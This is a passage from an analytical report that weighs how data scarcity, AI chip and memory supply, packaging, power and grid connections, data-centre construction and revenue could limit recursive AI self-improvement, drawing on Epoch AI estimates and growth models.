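
This is compatible with some of Millidge's claims, because the usual calculation of progress doesn't separate gains from better data from gains from better use of the same data. The difference matters for recursive self-improvement because an automated researcher working on a fixed dataset can find a more efficient algorithm, but can't discover facts that the dataset doesn't contain.

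A learner as efficient as a person would need very little data by today's standards. Tom Davidson expects AI researchers to find such an algorithm quickly, and argues that human learning shows one is possible. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. But this comparison leaves out the 16 years the teenager has already spent watching the world move. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, similarly argues that people see and hear a great deal before they learn to speak.

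The human example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long the search for it will take. Davidson thinks an algorithm that could learn law, games and drug discovery from digital practice would probably need only a small sample of human work to move into other fields. Reed expects automated researchers to be particularly bad at inventing new ways of learning. He also objects that even an efficient learner can't use data that doesn't exist. If a skill takes ten real examples to learn, somebody still has to produce them, and in drug trials or chip manufacturing each one can take months.

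Deployment would supply some of the training data. An agent working in thousands of offices would encounter more mistakes and corrections in a day than any contractor could write, and a sample-efficient model could learn a great deal from them. Today's models benefit less because they do not normally learn while they work and office work rarely comes with a clear score.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

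Most of these arguments treat capability as one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic value elsewhere. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on narrow capability, because broad capability does not feed back into research.

Growth in broad capability can therefore slow while the loop accelerates. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 10 per cent, but data for other work is so scarce that each doubling also weakens the effect of better algorithms on broad capability by 20 per cent. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by 12 per cent with each doubling (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). After five doublings, efficiency is growing 61 per cent faster than at the start, and broad capability about half as fast. Broad capability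 would accelerate too only if the effect weakened by less than about 9 per cent per doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, and expect it to extend to other easily checked work, including much of mathematics. They call the sharp division between narrow and broad acceleration a strong simplification. Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress. For example, a narrow system optimized only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would quickly ease the shortage of data for everything else.

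Models' benchmark scores have already risen faster than their ability to do practical work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. This result supports the division, but it also weakens the case for putting research on the narrow side, because Epoch AI is a research institute and at least some of the work the models failed at was presumably research.

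How much data limits the loop's speed therefore depends on how much of AI research can be checked. Writing code, speeding up a training run and finding the cause of a failure mostly can be, and AI can practise them on tasks that it increasingly builds itself. A choice of what to study can be checked only by running an experiment, if at all. At OpenAI, people still supplied the core ideas for GPT-6 Astra. If research judgement turns out to need years of hard-won examples, a lack of data would keep the research response low, and people would remain the bottleneck however good the coding agents became.

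A shortage of data is likely to limit the range of skills that recursive self-improvement reaches before it limits the speed of improvement. AI laboratories have the most data, the best graders and the most willing experts for their own work, and much less for medicine, management or manufacturing. A model could therefore get much better at improving models while remaining mediocre at accounting. That could still slow self-improvement later, because customers pay mainly for broad capability, and their payments help buy the next generation of chips.

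## Chips, memory and packaging

The computing power of the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1), according to an early 2026 estimate by Epoch AI based on the main chip designers' sales. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

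That average includes an exceptional 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that sales had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over three years, that rate would multiply annual sales by 16, compared with 36 at 3.3-fold a year. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any further slowdown could also be temporary, since Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, had not yet reached the company's sales figures in July 2026.

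### More chips and better chips

Computing power grows when factories make more chips and when each chip does more calculations. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, the largest chip designer, go back far enough to separate the two effects. The table shows annual growth between third quarters.

| Period | Number of Nvidia chips sold | Computing power per chip | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
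| 2022 to 2024 | 2.2× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 0.97× | 2.9× | 2.9× |
| 2022 to 2025 | 1.7× | 1.9× | 3.2× |

Until 2024, most of the growth in computing power came from selling more chips. The following year, Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips but nearly three times as much computing power, because customers switched from the H100 to the Blackwell generation, whose chips are about 2.5 times as powerful. The number of chips fell because Nvidia almost stopped selling the H20, a much weaker chip for the Chinese market. The number of other chips it sold rose by 28 per cent.

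A three-year period that includes two changes of chip generation probably overstates the gain per chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the long-run improvement at about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Part of that improvement came from using fewer bits in each calculation, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. The usual formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further gains from this source.

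Better chips can also use more of a scarce input. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, while the older H200 has 141, so making the same number of chips takes about twice as much memory.

Computing power alone may understate how many AI researchers the new chips can run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index used to measure that capacity also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

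### From lithography machine to server

The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. A chip company that wants another advanced production line has to wait for ASML to deliver the machines.

TSMC, in Taiwan, uses the machines to make logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the calculations. It has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for making advanced logic dies and makes nearly all AI chips, whichever company designed them. Epoch AI estimates that a finished chip ships about 16 weeks after its logic die leaves the production line.

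So far, logic has been the easiest component to get more of. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced wafers for their AI chips in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. But they could triple their use only once, because a second tripling would take more wafers than the world's factories currently make. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Rubin and other new AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

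The logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. AI companies already buy more than 90 per cent of the supply, so there are almost no other buyers for them to outbid.

TSMC then places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections into the space. It calls this process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. That capacity grew from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, based on the midpoints of analysts' estimates. The shortage eased within about a year, although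 the four designers still take 80 to 85 per cent of the supply.

Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the chips into servers, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave install them in data centres. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Because sales are growing so fast, even a short delay means that many of the chips sold are not yet running. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million of them were running if installation took three months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number at about 12 million if installation took six months.

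### The memory shortage

Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025 as packaging constraints eased. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. In December 2025, an executive vice president of Micron called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in his 25 years in the industry. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

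SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, and long-term agreements already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had given the same date in August at the groundbreaking of a factory in Indiana.

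New memory capacity takes years to build. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* reports that Chey Tae-won, whose group controls SK Hynix, said the industry is short of wafers by more than 20 per cent and needs four to five years to secure more. SK Hynix plans to finish a $13 billion HBM packaging and testing plant in South Korea at the end of 2027. Samsung expects its next memory factory to open by 2028, and Micron's $9.6 billion HBM plant in Hiroshima is not due to start production before 2028.

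In the meantime, manufacturers can make more HBM by making less ordinary memory, and they have done so for several years. Buyers of phones and PCs bear much of the cost. The research firm Gartner predicted in February 2026 that the combined price of memory and solid-state drives would rise 130 per cent by the end of the year. It expected PC shipments to fall by 10.4 per cent and smartphone shipments by 8.4 per cent. The shift in production gives AI companies more memory than the factory opening dates alone would suggest, but they compete for it with buyers of ordinary memory, which is also scarce.

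SK Hynix's forecast that the shortage will last until 2030 is open to doubt, partly because memory companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts at high prices. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company has just had its best quarter ever, with revenue of $78.3 billion. Kwak sees no sign of oversupply and expects any later downturn to be gentle, according to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). But memory has gone through several severe slumps in past decades, which manufacturers presumably didn't expect. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027, which fits the opening dates of the new plants better. Whether it lasts until 2030 depends mostly on how fast demand for AI grows after 2027.

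Chip and memory output is still growing quickly despite shortages, though it would grow faster without them. Micron's estimates of the HBM market rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of these shipments doubled over the quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

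### What tripling a laboratory's compute takes

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. To triple that in a year, it would need another 3.5 million. The world's stock roughly tripled to 20 million in 2025, so about 13 million were added that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, about 33 million more will be added, and OpenAI would need 10 to 11 per cent of them. Allowing for the uncertainty in OpenAI's starting point, the range is 7 to 13 per cent.

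That is quite achievable for one laboratory with enough money. But Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI also want more chips. Together with OpenAI, they were already using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The next table shows what share of each year's new chips these five laboratories would need if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | New chips, in millions of H100-equivalents | Share needed if all five triple every year | Share needed if all five quadruple every year |
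|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 37% | 55% |
| 2027 | 83 | 44% | 88% |
| 2028 | 208 | 53% | 141% |

The assumption that compute quadruples each year is in line with recent growth. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in May Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI's and Anthropic's would grow about as fast in 2026. If all five kept up that rate, they would need more chips in 2028 than the industry makes.

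The five laboratories look able to keep tripling their compute each year for several years, but only while chip production keeps growing at its recent pace. If the memory shortage cuts growth in chip sales to 1.5-fold a year from 2027, tripling would require 74 per cent of the new chips in 2027 and 147 per cent in 2028.

The largest AI laboratories would notice a shortage long before they used 100 per cent of the world's supply of AI chips, because cloud companies, smaller AI developers and social media recommendation systems need chips too. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May. Laboratories have also started renting from one another, which adds no chips to the world's supply. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to roughly a quarter of the computing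 capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

A leading laboratory can increase its compute faster than the chip industry grows for a few years by taking a larger share of the industry's output. Its recursive self-improvement therefore may not slow when the industry's growth does. Once a few laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. That total now grows about 2.5-fold a year, so keeping the laboratories' growth at fourfold would require the whole industry to expand much faster.

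Even if sales stayed at 33 million a year after 2026, the world's stock of compute would still grow by about 60 per cent in 2027 and nearly 40 per cent in 2028.

### Export controls and Taiwan

When growing demand causes a chip shortage, prices rise and pay for new factories. But government action or war can leave buyers without chips no matter how much they offer, and new factories may not be built to replace the lost supply.

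The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to the H20 in April 2025, and partly loosened them later that year. The controls severely constrain Chinese laboratories. Since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. Huawei, which has to use a separate manufacturing chain, made about 6 per cent of the AI chips sold in 2025. One of its newest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

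Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs data also suggests smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

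US export controls have probably eased the memory shortage for American laboratories. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new round of controls closed off most of that market. American chip designers have since bought nearly all the supply. Loosening the controls while memory is short would have the opposite effect, because memory used in chips for China would not be available for chips sold to American laboratories. Epoch AI notes that chips designed for China made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's sales when their export was legal.

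A blockade or an earthquake that closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan would affect everyone. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. If only logic die production stopped, buyers would keep receiving chips for about four months. If packaging stopped too, deliveries would end sooner, and the Korean memory makers would have few places to send their HBM.

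So much of the world's computing power is new that even a one-year halt in supply would leave the world with only 40 per cent of what it would otherwise have had, assuming a trend of 2.5-fold growth a year. Existing data centres would keep running, though, and their chips would remain useful for some time. Epoch AI found that developers typically still trained leading models on a chip design 3.9 years after its release.

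Research would then continue on a nearly fixed stock of chips, as in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Its pace would depend much more on how well the work of AI researchers can substitute for experiments.

### Better designs and more factories

AI could also help to relieve the shortage. Forethought distinguishes between chip technology feedback, in which AI designs better chips, and chip production feedback, in which AI helps to make more of them. In the economic model described earlier, chips are an outside input, but with either kind of feedback their supply or quality would depend partly on AI progress. Progress could then sustain itself with a weaker contribution from software, though only after a delay, which differs greatly between the two kinds of feedback.

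A better chip design can use existing factories. Nvidia's recent generations reached the market about two years apart, with the H100 in 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Once a design is ready, it spreads quickly. Blackwell rose from 17 per cent of the AI chips Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024 to 86 per cent three quarters later. AI could shorten the design work, but the chips would still take the same 16 weeks to manufacture.

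If AI designed a chip that got 50 per cent more computing power out of the same wafers and memory, the one-time gain would equal about five months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. To speed up growth permanently, AI would have to raise the yearly rate of improvement. For example, if computing power per chip doubled each year instead of growing 1.6-fold, and the number of chips kept growing 1.7-fold, total computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold.

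Designers would also have to use less memory, because it is in short supply. Newer chips already do this to some extent. The B300 has about 114 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent of computing power, a fifth less than the H200's 141. But a chip with less memory may do just as well in a benchmark of raw calculation and be much worse at running the agents that are supposed to do AI research.

Raising output at existing factories is another relatively quick option. Some dies on every wafer are faulty, and AI might help engineers find out why. If 80 per cent of a factory's dies work, raising that to 90 per cent would yield 12.5 per cent more chips from the same wafers, and eliminating every fault would yield 25 per cent more.

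Beyond that, making more chips requires more factories. However much AI helps with the engineering, the factories still have to be built, and ASML still has to build and ship the machines. If the memory industry started adding wafer capacity at the end of 2026 and took the four to five years Chey gives, the extra output would arrive in 2030 or 2031. If AI halved that time, the output would arrive around the start of 2029. By then, the time horizons of AI agents would have doubled about six more times if they kept their recent pace of one doubling every four months.

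## Electricity and data-centre construction

The largest AI data centres now need about a gigawatt of electricity, more than the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. Most of this demand falls on grids in the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips.

### From empty land to a running site

A developer first needs land and permits, including an air-pollution permit if the site will burn gas. It then constructs the buildings and installs transformers to lower the grid's voltage for the servers, along with cooling for the chips. Epoch AI assumes by default that fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network takes another 150 days after the roof is on.

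A data centre's electricity has to come from the grid or from the developer's own power plant. Before a grid operator connects anything large, it simulates how power would flow at peak demand, works out which lines would overload and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the developer accepts the cost, the operator plans the physical connection, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that power plants with agreements signed in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months for them, and that the whole wait for a connection grew from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

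Data centres wait in a separate queue that works similarly. Because operators take requests in order of arrival, developers file speculative ones early, sometimes for the same project in several places. When a developer withdraws a request, the operator may have to redo the studies for the requests behind it. Texas designed its process for 40 to 50 large projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

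The table combines the grid figures with construction times that Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 essay.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Data centre of more than a gigawatt | 1 to 3 years |
| Large power plant, construction only | 2 to 3 years |
| Agreement to connect a power plant to the grid | 2.9 years (median, 2023) |
| Entire wait to connect a power plant | 4.6 years (median, 2023) |

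The grid connection is the slowest step. A finished data centre could sit idle for a year or more until a new power plant is connected, unless the local grid has spare power or the developer generates its own.

### Lead times and the growth of compute

In the same essay, Epoch AI argues that lead times lengthen as projects get bigger, and that this will slow the growth of compute. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and hundreds of thousands usually need a new data centre. Even larger projects require new power plants and eventually new chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though one passage implies eight months.

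The other part of the argument is that investors don't know what the next expansion will earn, so they wait to see how the last one did, and the delays add up. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would own a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI expects this around 2035.

Most of that five-year delay seems to come from investors waiting to order new capacity. If they ordered ahead, a constant lead time wouldn't slow growth, because new capacity would still arrive every year. Even then, a lead time that rose by a year with each tenfold increase would cause some delay. OpenAI would reach $1 trillion a little under two years late, in about 2032, because going there from $15 billion takes 1.8 tenfold increases.

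So far, companies have waited little before expanding. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 are roughly triple its 2025 budget, which is faster than the essay's trend. SpaceXAI had already built half the roof of a third building at Colossus 2, its Memphis data centre, when the first two reached full power.

Colossus 2 is also a good test of the construction estimates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates each stage from satellite images and company filings. Crews began clearing land at the end of February 2025. Less than eight months later the site had 239 megawatts of IT power, the power available to its computing hardware. It reached 490 megawatts by April 2026 and 946 megawatts by mid-June, fifteen and a half months after clearing began.

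Colossus 2 took 472 days to build, which is near the fast end of the range for a site its size but still fits the claim that bigger projects take longer. Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100s, took 122 days. Colossus 2 has 11 times the computing power and took 350 days longer, or about 11 months per tenfold increase, though two sites from one unusually fast builder don't establish a trend. Building in phases shortens the wait for usable capacity, and a quarter of Colossus 2's was running after eight months.

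Other large sites have roughly kept to schedule or moved ahead of it. The developer Crusoe planned to bring OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. By November it had 824 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), or about 1.15 gigawatts with the usual allowance for cooling. Meta's Hyperion is now due in 2028, rather than in late 2029 or 2030 as forecast in the 2025 essay. The largest site in November, at 1,037 megawatts, was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. That site was corn and soybean fields in early 2024, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

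The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but the next doubling looks slower. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, so doubling New Carlisle's current capacity will take about 18 months. However, Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, and a builder as fast as SpaceXAI could start a larger one in 2027 and finish it before Fairwater reaches that capacity.

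### How much power the largest runs will need

The power that a training run draws depends on how much computing it does, how efficient the chips are and how long it lasts:

power = operations ÷ (operations per joule × running time)

If each year training compute grows fourfold, chips become 1.4 times as efficient and runs get 15 per cent longer, then annual power demand grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.5.

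*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, forecasts how much power the largest AI training runs will need. According to S&P Global, EPRI put the largest runs of 2025 at 100 to 150 megawatts and expects 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Sixteen gigawatts is close to 1 per cent of all US generating capacity.

Halving the length of a training run doubles the power it needs for the same amount of compute. Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, down from 26 to 50 per cent. Faster research favours shorter runs, so a strong feedback loop would reach the limits of its power supply earlier than the forecast implies.

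Existing sites are big enough for the 2028 forecast if a laboratory uses a whole site for one run. The 2030 forecast is harder to meet because even 4 gigawatts is nearly twice Fairwater's planned IT power.

The combined capacity of AI data centres worldwide reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI and EPRI projected 100 gigawatts by 2030 if growth continued at its 2025 rate. In 2025 Anthropic expected the US AI sector alone to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

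### Whether chips wait for power

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think-tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress also treats power as the main bottleneck, though it argues that the country has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centres. Epoch AI thinks power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe.

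Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. If the industry sells 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as the recent trend suggests, the new chips would need roughly 28 gigawatts at that rate. If 72 per cent of them go to the United States, as in recent years, those chips would need about 20 gigawatts, plus power for cooling.

S&P Global estimates that utility power demand from all US data centres will reach 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, an increase of 18 gigawatts, or 28 per cent. The increase is slightly less than the new AI chips would need, and some of it will go to data centres that don't do AI. But on-site generation could cover the difference, and some chips sold late in the year won't be running until 2027. The estimates are too rough to show an overall shortage of power in 2026, but they suggest there will be little spare capacity.

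Installation times in 2025, however, suggest that chips were scarcer than power for the industry as a whole, even though particular sites were short of power. If buyers had more chips than they could power, the delay between delivery and use should have grown. At CoreWeave it fell from months to weeks, while memory supply was limiting chip production.

If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, the power that new chips need will grow about 1.8-fold a year, reaching about 50 gigawatts in 2027. That would bring the world total past 100 gigawatts three years ahead of the projection. The memory shortage may prevent this by limiting chip sales, but power becomes the more likely limit as new memory factories open.

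### Ways around the grid

Companies will pay a lot to avoid waiting for power because the chips cost so much more than the electricity. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion. If its equipment is useful for four years, a month's delay wastes about $750 million. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a month's electricity costs about $100 million. SpaceXAI could therefore save money even by paying several times the grid price if that got the site running a few months sooner.

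When xAI's Colossus 1 opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. For Colossus 2, it put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed campuses also plan to generate their own power off the grid. On average, off-grid power costs more than grid power and is less reliable, and the pollution angers neighbours.

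Batteries can cover short gaps in power supply. Colossus 2 needs about 1.3 gigawatts including cooling, so running it through a four-hour peak would take a little over 5 gigawatt-hours of storage. The batteries have to be recharged, so they help a site that is short of power only at peak times but not one that is short all day.

A data centre could also switch off when the grid is busiest. Operators build grids for a few hours of extreme demand a year, so much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* reports a Duke University study's finding that US grids could connect roughly 100 gigawatts in the near term without new power plants or lines if the new users cut their demand during peaks. At Colossus 2, 50 hours a year without power would waste about $50 million of equipment life, far less than a month's delay would cost. But the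 national total may not reflect local bottlenecks, and grid operators' rules mostly don't reward this flexibility.

A laboratory can connect several sites for its largest training runs. Epoch AI has described how a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres could share a 10-gigawatt run, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The amount of data is a bigger problem than the distance, since light crosses 3,000 kilometres of fibre in about 15 milliseconds. If a model has five trillion parameters and the sites exchange two bytes for each one at every training step, they must send 10 terabytes per step, which takes eight seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. If a step takes a minute, the sites can easily exchange one step's results while computing the next, but if it takes two seconds, the chips will be idle most of the time.

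Experiments and AI researchers are easier to spread across sites, because each trial run or agent can work in one place without constantly exchanging data with the others. The difficulty of powering a single enormous site therefore limits final training runs more than it limits research.

### The Texas pause and local opposition

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the main Texas grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped letting new data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. In September, Abbott halted their environmental permits.

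State regulators began issuing permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. Abbott has since lost re-election, and La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws.

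The Texas pause on data-centre interconnections is holding up less capacity than the size of the queue suggests. The queue contained requests for more than 474 gigawatts, five times the grid's record demand, but ERCOT has put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier. Even that tier is more than twice the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that sites that generate all their own power may be exempt, which gives developers another reason to build gas plants on site.

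Local opposition is also stopping projects elsewhere, although the published totals differ. The research service Heatmap Pro counted six projects ended by local opposition in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 25 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro counted at least $260 billion of cancelled investment in 2026 by the end of September, half of it in the last three months. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives $64 billion for those three months.

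Data Center Watch's count, which also includes delays, fell between the first and second quarters of 2026. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) report lists 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The second-quarter total was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, the $260 billion in lost projects reported by Heatmap Pro would have paid for about 7 gigawatts, a quarter of the power that the AI chips sold in 2026 need. But most of the projects that fail do so early, so the loss affects capacity planned for later years. Developers can also sometimes build elsewhere or proceed despite opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Statewide bans are harder to avoid, and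 New York now has a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres.

### What cheaper AI labour could shorten

AI could save the most time on computer work, such as designing buildings, writing permit applications and running the simulations that grid operators need before they approve a connection. The median power plant took 34 months to reach a connection agreement, and much of that was spent waiting for other people's studies. If operators had as many engineers as they wanted, they could study each request soon after it arrived and quickly redo the studies when another project withdrew.

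But developers could use the same cheap labour to file many more speculative requests. They have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests they have made since 2000. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, which would discourage speculative requests. AI could help run the auction, but regulators would have to approve it first.

Once an agreement is signed, crews still have to build the transmission lines, and factories have to make the transformers and turbines. The difference between the two medians suggests that this stage takes most of two years. Better planning can stop crews from waiting for parts, and Epoch AI mentions robots as a way to speed up construction but calls the idea very speculative. SpaceXAI built most of a gigawatt in under 16 months with human crews, so the typical project has plenty of room to improve. Engineering skill won't persuade a town to accept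 a data centre, however, and AI labour could not have ended the Texas pause, which depends on an audit, a commission and a governor-elect who wants legislators to act first.

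## Revenue, investment and the cost of growth

A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the compute and data used to build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues describe this economic loop at two scales. For one laboratory, output means its revenue or budget, and a bigger budget buys more chips at roughly the going price. For the whole economy, output means GDP, which AI has to raise before there is more to invest.

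The loop already works for individual companies, but there is little sign of it in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If the whole US economy gained that much, it would produce about $250 billion more a year, roughly a third of what the four largest cloud companies are spending on buildings and equipment in 2026.

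### Three channels that add up

On its own, the loop through AI research needs a strength above 1 to sustain acceleration. If money is included, two more channels add to it. Better models earn money that buys training compute and data, which improve models directly, even if nobody discovers anything. The money also buys chips for experiments and AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms. The sum of the three channels has to exceed 1. In the terms of the earlier calibration, the condition is

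r·x·c + y·(t + d) + y·r·c·k > 1

The first term is the research loop, which is the product of the return to research (r), the research response (x) and the capability response (c). The budget response (y) is the proportional rise in a laboratory's budget for each extra ECI point. The variable t is the gain in capability from more training compute, d is the gain from more data, and k is the share of research effort that comes from compute.

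Cunningham and colleagues have not yet put numbers into this version, but their calibration allows a rough estimate. It gives 0.56 for the research loop and 6.5 for both c and t. If compute is two-thirds of research effort and data adds nothing, the sum is 0.56 + 10.8y. This exceeds 1 if y is above about 0.04, meaning that each ECI point raises the budget by more than about 4 per cent. With the lower productivity gains from METR's survey, the research loop is weaker, and the budget has to rise by 7 to 8 per cent per ECI point to reach the same threshold.

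Revenue at leading laboratories has roughly tripled each year. One tripling spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is growth of about 7 per cent per point. The research loop could therefore be well below the threshold while all three channels together are close to or above it.

This estimate makes the economic loop look stronger than it is. The formula assumes that purchases of compute grow in proportion to the budget, but in a shortage part of the money goes into higher prices. If only half of the budget's growth turned into growth in compute, the required response would double. Some of the new customers would also have come without a better model, as more people heard about the old one. New chips and data centres take much longer to arrive than new algorithms, so a sum above 1 could still mean slow acceleration.

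In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole economy. AI that does some factory and office work raises output, which pays for more compute, while AI that does some research improves algorithms, chips and other technology. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In their model, this happens once AI performs 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, and 8 per cent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in producing final goods, because chip research has historically run into diminishing returns more slowly.

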